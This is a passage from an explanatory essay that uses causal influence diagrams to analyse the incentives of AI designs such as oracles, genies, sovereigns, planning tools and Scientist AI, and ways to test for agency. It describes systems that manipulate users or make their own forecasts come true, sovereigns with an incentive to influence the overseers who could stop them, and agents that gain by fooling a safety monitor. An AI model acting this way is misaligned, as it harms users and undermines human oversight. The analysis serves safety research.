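A genie that counts only the present command chooses the proper repair. If it counts both commands, it chooses the patch, which earns 1.8 compared with 1.45 for the proper repair. The patch earns more only because it leads to an easier second command. If the owner had asked for the booking system anyway, the patch would have earned only 1.4.

The genie waits for its next command in both cases, as Bostrom's definition requires. Waiting therefore doesn't determine whether the genie gains by influencing that command.

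Even when a genie is scored only on its present command, the job usually takes many steps, and the genie may gain from controlling anything that affects the job before it ends, which can include its own reward function and the person who gave the order. If the genie can ask questions during the job and the replies change what counts as success, the diagram has a path from its questions through the replies to its score. The genie could then gain by asking leading questions whose answers make the job easier.

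### Oracles and the next question

The same change affects an oracle. In the earlier example, the company fails with probability 0.9 if people read "fail" and 0.2 if they read "survive", so an oracle that answers only one question predicts failure.

Suppose the oracle's utility includes next week's question. If the company still exists, people ask the same question again, and the oracle can get 0.9 by answering "fail". If the company no longer exists, they ask who will buy its assets, which the oracle can predict only 30% of the time.

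| First answer | Expected score this week | Expected score next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| "Survive" | 0.8 | 0.78 | 1.58 |

The oracle now answers "survive" in the first week and "fail" in the second. It keeps the company alive for a week because questions about the company are easy to answer. Bostrom worries that an oracle might steer its users towards easier questions, which would be an example of this incentive.

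Erasing the oracle's memory between questions doesn't remove the incentive by itself. It deletes the information links from the first week to the second answer, but the first answer still affects what happens to the company, which affects the next question and therefore the total score. To remove the incentive, each answer's score must also depend only on the question it answers.

### Sovereigns

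A sovereign's utility adds up rewards over all later states instead of stopping after a last command. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on anything that the sovereign's actions can affect and that could affect a later reward. This includes people's requests, because a request to stop or do something else can change what happens next.

Scoring plans by the current reward function, and ignoring later changes to it, can remove a sovereign's incentive to change its mandate or prevent others from changing it. But the people who could cut its power are still part of the state, and the diagram still has a path through them to the sovereign's later rewards.

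Bostrom describes a sovereign that does whatever its makers would have commanded a genie to do. This design resembles direct learning. The sovereign's utility depends on its makers' wishes, which are fixed before it acts, so it can't raise its utility by changing them, though it may gain by finding out what they were.

A genie scored on all its later commands has the same kinds of incentive as a sovereign, even though people can give it a new order at every step. The incentives depend more on how far into the future the score extends than on how often the system takes orders.

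### Two kinds of planner

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents tools with the diagram for supervised learning, which has no arrow from answer to label. It uses the same diagram for Paul Christiano's act-based agents, although they are called agents rather than tools.

The diagram suits a tool that translates text or labels photographs. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is harder to fit because nobody supplies the program with correct routes. Its incentives depend on where the scores for its routes come from.

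Suppose a navigation program can show a driver one of two routes at rush hour. The main road takes 40 minutes and the back roads take 55. If the program shows the main road, the driver leaves at once. If it shows the back roads as the best route, the driver waits until evening, when the trip takes 25 minutes.

| Route shown | Minutes predicted for leaving now | Minutes actually driven |
|---|---|---|
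| Main road | 40 | 40 |
| Back roads | 55 | 25 |

A planner shows the main road if it uses its own model to compare the routes for a driver leaving now. If its score comes from actual driving times, it shows the back roads, because this makes the driver wait. If the driver left at once anyway, the drive would take 55 minutes instead of 25, so the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the departure time. The planner that uses its own model has no such incentive, because its score doesn't depend on when the driver leaves.

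The two planners differ in the same way as a recommender that maximises real clicks and one that maximises predicted clicks. The same caution about training applies. If the planner's model learns from records in which everyone who saw the back roads waited until evening, the model may predict 25 minutes for the back roads, and the planner may then make the same choice as the other planner.

### The dispute over tools

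Karnofsky's case for tools rests on leaving the decision to a person. In a diagram, this puts the person's choice between the program's output and the world. If the program scores plans by its own model, and the person's reaction plays no part in that score, the program gains nothing by tricking the person, and Karnofsky's claim about Google Maps holds. If the score depends on outcomes in the world, the program's output can affect those outcomes only through the person's choice, so keeping a person in charge gives the program an incentive to influence that person.

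Bostrom saw two places where trouble could arise even with a tool, one of which is the plan it produces. Suppose a charity asks a planner how to raise donations, and the planner tests each plan on a model of donors. The plan with the highest predicted donations may be to publish false stories. The planner has no instrumental control incentive on real donors, because its score depends only on the modelled ones. But anyone who follows the plan will deceive real people. A staff member who recognises the deception can refuse, but this protection disappears if the charity's software carries out every plan automatically.

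The other place is the search for a plan. A powerful program may have to decide how to search, for example which calculations to run first or where to store results. If each decision is scored on the quality of the final plan, a path can run from that decision through the state of the computer to the score. The program could then gain by obtaining more memory or processing time, even if its final output is only text. A simple route finder follows a fixed search procedure, so it makes no such decisions.

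The writer Gwern Branwen objected on economic grounds in 2016 that systems which act and learn from the results will outperform systems that only advise. In the navigation example, a company that compared the two planners on minutes driven would prefer the one that delays its users, since its trips take 25 minutes instead of 40. Even if the company never trains a planner on outcomes, choosing between finished planners this way favours the one that influences drivers.

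### Many narrow services

In 2019 Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single agent. One service might model the world, another might make plans and a third might choose between those plans. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent. Some can develop and train other services.

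In the diagram, one service's output is an input to another. Suppose a forecasting service passes its predictions to a planning service. If the forecaster is scored on old cases with known results, no path runs from its forecast through the plan to its score. If its score depends on whether its forecasts came true after people carried out the plans, it has the same incentive as an oracle whose answers people read. Dividing a system into services removes this incentive only if no service's score depends on how its output affects the world.

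*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* concedes that the collection of services as a whole doesn't fit naturally into a diagram of agents. A company might try many combinations of services and keep whichever earns the most revenue. This selection would favour combinations that influence customers, even if no individual service had an incentive to influence them.

### Scientist AI

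More recently, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to be very capable without having goals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. Bengio and colleagues say the design resembles earlier ideas for oracles.

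They argue that a system needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would have the first, very little of the second and none of the third. A system has goals in their sense if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program does, because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary image classifier doesn't, but one that gives double weight to a particular class does. (How to test whether a system counts as an agent is a separate question.)

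Under the path test, the classifier with double weight has no instrumental control incentive on the world if its labels are fixed. The company oracle does have one, because it gains by making its forecast come true, even though it scores the same for correctly predicting failure as for correctly predicting survival. A scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike is therefore not enough to remove the incentive. Bengio and colleagues warn that an oracle which maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

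They therefore also restrict training to a fixed set of data that the system's answers don't affect. The system then has the same diagram as a predictor with independent labels. As a further precaution, people could ask it what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, an idea close to the counterfactual oracle.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the restriction on training more precise. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning it can't favour a predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions. Developers therefore can't reward a predictor for good results. They also can't test several saved versions in the real world and keep the most accurate, because that could favour a version that makes its own predictions come true.

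Developers may train each new predictor on data that includes what happened after people used the previous one. Because the previous predictor influenced those outcomes, repeated retraining can lead to a self-fulfilling prediction. Bengio and colleagues propose that the predictor treat publishing a forecast as an event with its own effects. In the newspaper and bank run example, it could calculate that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Separate code, which people can inspect, then chooses one by explicit criteria such as safety. Somebody still has to choose which future to bring about, but that choice no longer happens inside the predictor.

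The training data also records ordinary text as a claim somebody made. The predictor would learn that someone wrote the sentence "I must not be switched off" and would try to explain why. A language model trained to continue such text might instead imitate the wish it expresses.

The safety argument rests on a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with the same training error. C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors directly, but they don't measure either number. Their argument also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or interactions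 between several predictors.

It also doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor. The 2025 paper points out that a user could keep asking the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then carry out each answer. The user and predictor together would act in the world even though the predictor has no goal.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use the predictor to restrain other AI systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and another program allows the patch only if the estimates meet fixed safety thresholds. If the agent's score depends on getting its patches installed, a path runs from its proposal through the predictor's estimate to that score. The agent may therefore gain by finding proposals whose risks the predictor underestimates, even though the predictor has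 no incentive to help it. So Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to be at least as capable as the system it restrains.

### The designs compared

The table covers one question, command or plan for every system except the sovereign. It assumes that text output can't alter the program that scores it, and that the genie and the sovereign receive whatever reward the current version of their reward function computes. Only the human-judged oracle is scored by a person, who judges the answer before it has affected anything else. "Yes" means that the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive.

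| System | World state | Judge | Reward function | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor with independent labels | No | No | No | No |
| Oracle whose answers people read | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human-judged oracle | No | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, without leaks and with a separate diagram for each mode | No | No | No | No |
| Genie that counts only the present command | Yes | No | Yes | No |
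| Sovereign | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planner scored by its own model | No | No | No | No |
| Planner scored on outcomes | Yes | No | No | No |

A system's incentive class is the set of variables marked "yes" for it. This set is empty for the predictor with independent labels, the counterfactual oracle and the planner scored by its own model, so all three are in the same class. The oracle whose answers people read is in the same class as the planner scored on outcomes. One of Bostrom's designs can therefore have the same incentives as another design but different incentives from a second version of the same design.

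The human-judged oracle, the genie and the sovereign are each alone in their incentive class, but small changes would put them in a different one. If the genie scores its plans by its current reward function and ignores later changes to it, it shares a class with the oracle whose answers people read. If it counts later commands and its reward function can still change, it shares a class with the sovereign. If a person grades the genie's work, it also has an incentive on the judge. An oracle that counts all its later questions has an incentive on the world state and on later requests, and so does a sovereign that scores its plans by its current reward function and ignores later changes to it.

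## How can one test whether a system is an agent?

The comparison of the designs assumed that each system chooses its answers or actions to raise its score. Karnofsky denied that Google Maps does this. An analyst who models Google Maps with a decision node and a utility node already disagrees with him, because those labels imply that something chooses and has a purpose in choosing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed experiments that could support such labels or show that they are wrong.

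By one rough definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it "functional agency", because it concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

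### Mechanism nodes and the mouse

Kenton and colleagues express the definition in a graph by adding a mechanism node for every ordinary node. Each mechanism node represents how its ordinary node depends on its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the policy.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its decision with probability 0.75. Otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary graph is D → X → U. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be.

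A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. The probability that it finds the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | "Right" earns | "Left" earns | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
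| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

In the last row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse does best by aiming left and sliding right. Changing either mechanism can reverse the mouse's choice, so the graph has an arrow from each mechanism to the policy.

These arrows run from things that happen after the decision to the rule behind it, which is possible because a mechanism covers many occasions. Suppose somebody puts the mouse in the grid repeatedly, and it learns from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese in every round changes a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. But if somebody interferes in only one round, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse cannot adapt and goes right as usual.

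### Terminal edges

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only because of the cheese. The experimenter can tell the two apart by cutting the connection between a variable and whatever it affects, letting the mouse learn about the cut, and then changing the variable's mechanism again. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on its position, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from the ice to the policy disappears. The arrow from the mechanism of U remains, because U doesn't affect anything else in the graph and so has no connection to cut.

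Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that survives this cut a terminal edge if the adaptation also stops once the decision no longer affects anything. A mouse that can't influence where it ends up has nothing to gain from changing its policy. If a mechanism kept responding when the decision had no effects, it would be responding for some reason other than the decision's consequences.

### From experiments to labels

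The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Pick two nodes, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and record whether the second changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair in both directions, including the mechanism nodes.
2. For each arrow between two mechanism nodes, make the two cuts described above and mark the arrow as terminal if it meets both conditions.
3. Label an ordinary node a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Everything else is a chance node.
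4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms.

For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from the mechanism of U to the policy. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance node. In a chain of physical causes with no agent, no mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds only chance nodes.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

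- Causal paths link each agent's decisions and utilities into one group, which contains at least one of each and shares no node with another agent's group.
- After every intervention, agents choose optimally in every situation they could face.
- An agent with several equally good policies picks among them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal edges enter.
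- The experimenter can make any node depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The second assumption is hard to meet in practice because a system that learns imperfectly may not find the better policy and so fail to adapt. The fourth more or less assumes that there are no false positives. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the real decisions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

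The first assumption fails for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share one utility, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In another example, one agent's action affects a second agent's utility but has no direct path to the first agent's own utility, and the procedure wrongly labels that action a chance node.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

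A thermostat switches the heater on when the room is cold. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. By this definition the thermostat isn't an agent, because its rule for responding to the temperature never changes. If its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent.

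By this test, the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The finished policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer changes.

A finished system can do harm even if it isn't an agent. Consider the oracle that learned to answer "fail" because its forecasts caused a panic. Suppose its developers stop training it and investors later stop reading its forecasts. It still answers "fail", although this is now right only 30% of the time. Because it doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent. But while investors were still reading its forecasts, the frozen oracle did the same damage as one that was still learning. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that a test for goal-directed behaviour often has to include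 that process.

### Testing the four designs

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss Bostrom's designs, but the test applies to them if we count training as part of the system.

One example is a predictor trained on companies that nobody made forecasts about. Three in ten of them failed, so it answers "survive". If eight in ten had failed, training would have produced "fail" instead, so the policy responds to the mechanism of the world state. This response would stop if training no longer rewarded correct answers more than wrong ones. The terminal edge therefore comes from the mechanism of the reward, and the predictor counts as an agent whose utility is accuracy, whether or not its answers affect any company.

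Even a plain predictor passes the basic test, so the test doesn't separate tools from the other designs, and the experimenter has to be more selective about what to change. The mechanism of the world state includes both how often companies fail when nobody reads a forecast and how a forecast affects them. The table shows how four systems would answer after training in three different worlds. In the third world, the chance of failure is 0.9 after people read "fail" and 0.2 after they read "survive".

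| System | 3 in 10 fail, forecasts have no effect | 8 in 10 fail, forecasts have no effect | 3 in 10 fail without a forecast, forecasts cause a panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always prints "survive" | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Predictor trained on companies without forecasts | Survive | Fail | Survive |
| Counterfactual oracle without leaks | Survive | Fail | Survive |
| Oracle rewarded for what happens after people read its answer | Survive | Fail | Fail |

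Like the rock, the first program does not adapt. The other three systems adapt to the failure rate, but only the last one adapts when the effect of its answers changes.

A single comparison isn't enough to show that a system is not an agent. With the milder panic, in which "fail" raises the chance of failure only to 0.75, the rewarded oracle answers "survive", just as it does when forecasts have no effect. An experimenter who tried only that panic would miss that the effect of a forecast can change the oracle's answer.

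A positive result can also mislead. Suppose a developer keeps retraining a predictor on the latest outcomes and it gets stuck on "fail" during the stronger panic. If forecasts then lost their effect, only three in ten companies would fail, and the next round of retraining would produce "survive". The policy adapts to a change in the effect of its answers, even though no round of training rewarded that effect. Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, arguing that only a system that adapts can be trying to influence a variable systematically. That argument rules out systems that never adapt, but it doesn't show that every system that adapts is trying to influence something.

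A further experiment distinguishes the rewarded oracle from the retrained predictor by changing what happens after the answer that the system does not give. If the chance of failure after "survive" fell from 0.2 to 0.05, "survive" would earn 0.95, and the rewarded oracle would switch to it. The retrained predictor would stay on "fail", because its data never include a company for which people had read the answer "survive".

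The same test works for genies. The genie that counts two commands would switch from the quick patch to the proper repair if the owner were going to ask for the booking system regardless, whereas a genie that counts only the present command chooses the proper repair in both cases.

Among planning tools, the navigation program scored on actual driving times would switch to the main road if drivers always left at once, while the planner that scores routes by its own model would show the main road either way. One could test a sovereign by training it with overseers who can't stop it. If this changes how it behaves towards them, its policy responds to their power over it.

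### Judging by behaviour alone

Experiments like these require control over the world in which a system learns. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a method that needs only a record of what the system did. It compares describing the system as a "device", by a mapping from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description. The paper illustrates this with the path of an object through a small grid.

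Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a question of compression, namely whether a goal describes the behaviour more briefly than a list of responses would. They object that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description is already too short for any goal to shorten it. They also object that the method may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does.

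MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random. The assumption has to allow for mistakes, so they consider every level of expected utility that the system could reach and take the most random policy that reaches it. The score comes from whichever of these policies predicts best. For one decision with n options, it is

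G = max over π* of E[log π*(D | observations)] − log(1/n)

where D is what the system actually does. In their version of the example, the mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

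The score is zero for any utility that the system can't affect. A predictor whose answers nobody reads is therefore not goal-directed towards a company's fate, which agrees with the path test.

When answers do affect the company, the measure and the path test can give different results. Suppose half the companies an oracle sees are strong and half are weak. Strong companies fail with probability 0.8 if people read "fail" and 0.1 if they read "survive". For weak companies, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. An oracle rewarded for accuracy answers "survive" for strong companies and "fail" for weak ones. It has an instrumental control incentive on the fate of both kinds, but its goal-directedness towards keeping companies alive is zero because it helps half of them and harms the other half by the same amount. Its goal-directedness towards accuracy is the maximum, 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues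 explain that a system may have an incentive to make an intermediate variable take different values in different circumstances, so it need not appear to pursue that variable as a goal.

They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

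Like Orseau and colleagues' method, the measure can mistake accidental success for pursuit of a goal. The program that always prints "survive" scores 0.69 for accuracy as long as fewer than half the companies fail. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the circumstances in which one observes the system, and suggest combining the measure with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues.

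### Where the analyst draws the line

MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal definition doesn't establish which nodes are mechanisms. One can draw the mouse's world with the location of the cheese as a mechanism or as an ordinary node that the mouse observes. The procedure finds an agent in the first graph but not in the second, although both describe essentially the same situation. Ryan Carey, commenting under zac_kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), likewise wrote that the definition works well when the variables are already neatly divided into mechanisms and ordinary variables.

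The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes, as Kenton and colleagues show with a thermometer. If the graph includes the thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the graph includes the blueprint but not correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider each label reasonable in its context. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether a system is an agent at all is always relative to such choices, including where one draws the system's boundary. For example, the verdict on a thermostat changes when the boundary includes its designers.

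### Does a frozen language model pass?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, which would make the model a frozen policy and not an agent. But the model may act differently if a user tells it that the rules of a task have changed. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, noting that one can easily tell a person about such a change in words.

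Whether a language model counts as an agent depends on how one represents the prompt. If the whole prompt is an observation, the model applies one fixed rule to whatever it reads, as a thermostat does. If the task description in the prompt instead sets the mechanisms, and the policy is the rule the model follows within that task, then the policy can adapt, even though the weights are the same in both cases. The second representation is more useful for predicting what the model will do when a task changes, and researchers can test it by changing the task.

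Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran such a test on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model moved through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Its behaviour therefore mostly, but not fully, adapted to what the key could do. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key.

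The test isn't decisive, because the door's absence was visible in the grid, so a fixed rule such as "fetch the key if there is a door" would produce the same adaptation. Such a rule would be a less plausible explanation if the model adapted to a change unlike anything in its training.

A model may also have to discover a change. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, the sorting rule changes without warning and the player has to work out the new one from feedback. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that a model's errors in this task came more often from keeping to the old rule than from other mistakes. The paper interprets the low number of other mistakes as a sign of focus on the task. For the causal test, the relevant errors are those in which the model kept to the old rule, since they are failures to adapt.

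Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something else, namely how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random choice gives 15 cm on average, a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it reaches 16.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.7, because it gained 1.4 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm. Dividing by the gain that the model's skill allows avoids mistaking a lack of skill for a lack of effort.

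The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which would compete with careful measuring. The researchers leave open whether language models are best understood as agents.

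*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to the causal definition because it varies the consequences of success. Seven models each wrote pairs of texts, such as essays or grant abstracts, from prompts that differed only in what would happen if the text succeeded, for example how many lives it would save. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the texts. If a model's preferences over outcomes moved it as profit moves a firm, the text with the preferred outcome should tend to be better. The paper instead reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour.

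How a model arrives at an action matters too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt for one decision with part of the model's reasoning for another. The model then gave a probability of about 60 to 67% to the action that matched the inserted reasoning, and 13 to 17% to the action it had originally chosen for that prompt. A model can therefore act on reasoning from a different situation even when its prompt correctly describes the current one.

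Behaviour in a test can also mislead. Arghal and colleagues point out that a model may fail because it lacks the ability, and that a model with different goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals. They therefore also examined the model's internal activations, recovered a rough map of the grid from them, and found that the model's moves broadly fitted that map. They also cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which argues that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or several agents interact. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also looks inside models, but studies whether a goal's internal encoding lasts while the model carries out a task. It distinguishes this from pursuing a goal despite disturbances, which is closer to what the causal definition requires.

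One could test an oracle built from a language model with prompts that describe the same company and differ only in how readers would react to the forecast. An honest forecaster also has to take its readers into account, so a change of answer would not be enough to show that the model selects answers for their effects. The test would be more informative if the prompts changed only the consequences of the answer the model does not usually give. Suppose the model answers "fail" when that forecast would come true 90% of the time and "survive" would come true 80% of the time, but switches to "survive" when the prompt raises the second figure to 95%. Both answers would have been honest under either prompt, so the switch would suggest that the model picks whichever outcome it can predict more reliably.

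## How much does the answer depend on how the diagram is drawn?

Experiments can establish which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, but even a correctly labelled diagram can mislead about incentives. Kenton and colleagues show this with the recommender that maximises predicted clicks. They also analyse a training method for which one wrong label makes an incentive disappear from the diagram.

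### What the recommender's diagram leaves out

The path test finds no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions, because the recommender's score comes from predicted clicks. But the diagram doesn't show whether engineers fitted the predictor to ordinary click logs, which also reflect how earlier posts changed people's opinions.

Mechanism nodes make this visible. The mechanism of later opinions is how people's opinions respond to posts. The mechanism of the score is the formula that turns a post and a model of the user into predicted clicks. When that formula is learned from past behaviour, one arrow runs to it from the mechanism of later opinions, and another runs from it to the recommender's policy.

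If provocative posts stopped polarising people, new logs would contain fewer clicks on those posts, the engineers would refit the predictor, and the recommender might switch to calm posts. Its policy depends on how posts influence people, even though influencing the present user can't raise its score.

Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. The example doesn't require that interpretation, because adaptation alone doesn't show goal-directed influence, as the retrained predictor illustrated. But they are right that the same graph fits two recommenders, only one of which has a policy that depends on how posts change people's minds.

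To fix the problem, engineers have to change how they obtain the predictor. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts that people see individually, but this still leaves the effect a single post has on its reader before they click. Path-specific objectives deal with that effect too, provided the designers can estimate what someone with unchanged opinions would click. In a simulation, engineers could check the repair by changing how users' opinions respond to posts, collecting new data and fitting the predictor again. If the repair works, the prediction formula should stay the same.

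### When to trust the path test

Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the path test only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. A policy may respond to how the world works and how the score is calculated, but those mechanisms must not respond to the policy or to each other.

Many physical mechanisms meet this condition. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however high its towns are. Machine-learning researchers often assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way. The assumption can fail when agents help produce the data, as in sociological records or the data that a reinforcement learning system generates during training.

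An ordinary diagram can't show whether the condition holds. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, translating a diagram into a graph with mechanism nodes and back recovers the original diagram. Translating a graph with mechanism nodes into a diagram and back recovers the original graph only if every mechanism that an arrow enters belongs to a decision. The translation into a diagram drops all other arrows between mechanisms, so different systems can end up with the same diagram. In the recommender's case, the labelling procedure still correctly identifies the posts as the decision and predicted clicks as the utility.

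If a system breaks the condition, the lack of a path is not enough to show that its policy is independent of its influence on people, though the system doesn't necessarily have a hidden incentive. Kenton and colleagues suggest that researchers might extend the test to mechanisms that depend on each other, but they leave this to future work.

### The actor and the critic

In 2019 Paul Christiano privately raised an objection based on actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. One part of the system, the actor, chooses actions. The other part, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. In the model that Kenton and colleagues use, the two parts have different utilities:

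actor: Y = Q(A)

critic: W = −(R − Y)²

Here A is the action, Q(A) is the critic's estimate for that action, and R is the actual reward. The actor's objective is to choose the action with the highest estimate, and the critic's is to make its estimate match the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot with an actor and a critic earns 5 for taking the lift and 2 for taking the stairs. The critic learns these values and the actor learns to take the lift. If the lift then slows down so much that taking it earns only 1, the critic lowers its estimate and the actor switches to the stairs. Together, the two parts select actions for their effects on the world.

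If an analyst regards the actor as machinery that follows advice and draws it as a chance node, the critic is the only agent. The actor adapts to the critic over the course of training, so the critic's estimates don't affect the action within a single step. The only path from those estimates to the critic's utility runs through Y. The state of the world and the reward are not on this path, so the test finds no instrumental control incentive on either of them, and the critic looks like a passive predictor even though it is half of a system that acts.

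The labelling experiments reveal this mistake because the actor's policy adapts to the critic's estimates. The condition on mechanisms also reveals it, because an actor drawn as a chance node has a mechanism with incoming arrows.

A correct diagram of an actor-critic system has two agents, but the definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only one. Applying it to the actor and critic separately wouldn't help, because the actor's utility doesn't depend on the state of the world and the critic's estimates don't affect that state within a step. Kenton and colleagues say researchers need a new definition for influence that several agents exert jointly. Until then, an analyst can leave out the critic and treat the whole system as one agent with the diagram action → state → reward. This diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

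### Predictors that learn from their own effects

The recommender's problem also affects oracles. Suppose developers regularly retrain the company oracle on the outcomes of companies after people have read its forecasts about them. Each round on its own looks like ordinary supervised learning, and its diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the company.

We can see what happens over several rounds by using a method that Kenton and colleagues apply to a bandit algorithm. They draw two rounds, remove the first round's choice and outcome but keep their effects as arrows, and then merge the matching mechanisms from the two rounds.

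The oracle's policy in round one determines what people read, which affects which companies fail, and those failures become labels in round two. Once we remove the first round's answers and outcomes from the diagram, an arrow runs directly from the first policy to the mechanism for the second round's labels. When we merge the rounds, this becomes an arrow from the oracle's policy to the label mechanism. Because the label is a chance node, the retrained oracle does not meet the condition for trusting the path test.

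Another arrow runs back from the label mechanism to the policy, because training fits the policy to the labels. Unlike ordinary nodes, mechanisms may form a loop like this. A solution to the loop is a policy and a failure rate that produce each other, which is the same as a stable forecast in performative prediction.

The company example has two solutions because both answers are stable. If the outcome always contradicted the forecast, neither yes nor no would be a solution. Kenton and colleagues assume exactly one solution, so their formal results don't cover either case.

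Developers can remove the arrow by training only on companies that nobody made forecasts about. But forecasts about one company can also affect its suppliers and competitors. If those companies are in the training data, the oracle still influences its own labels.

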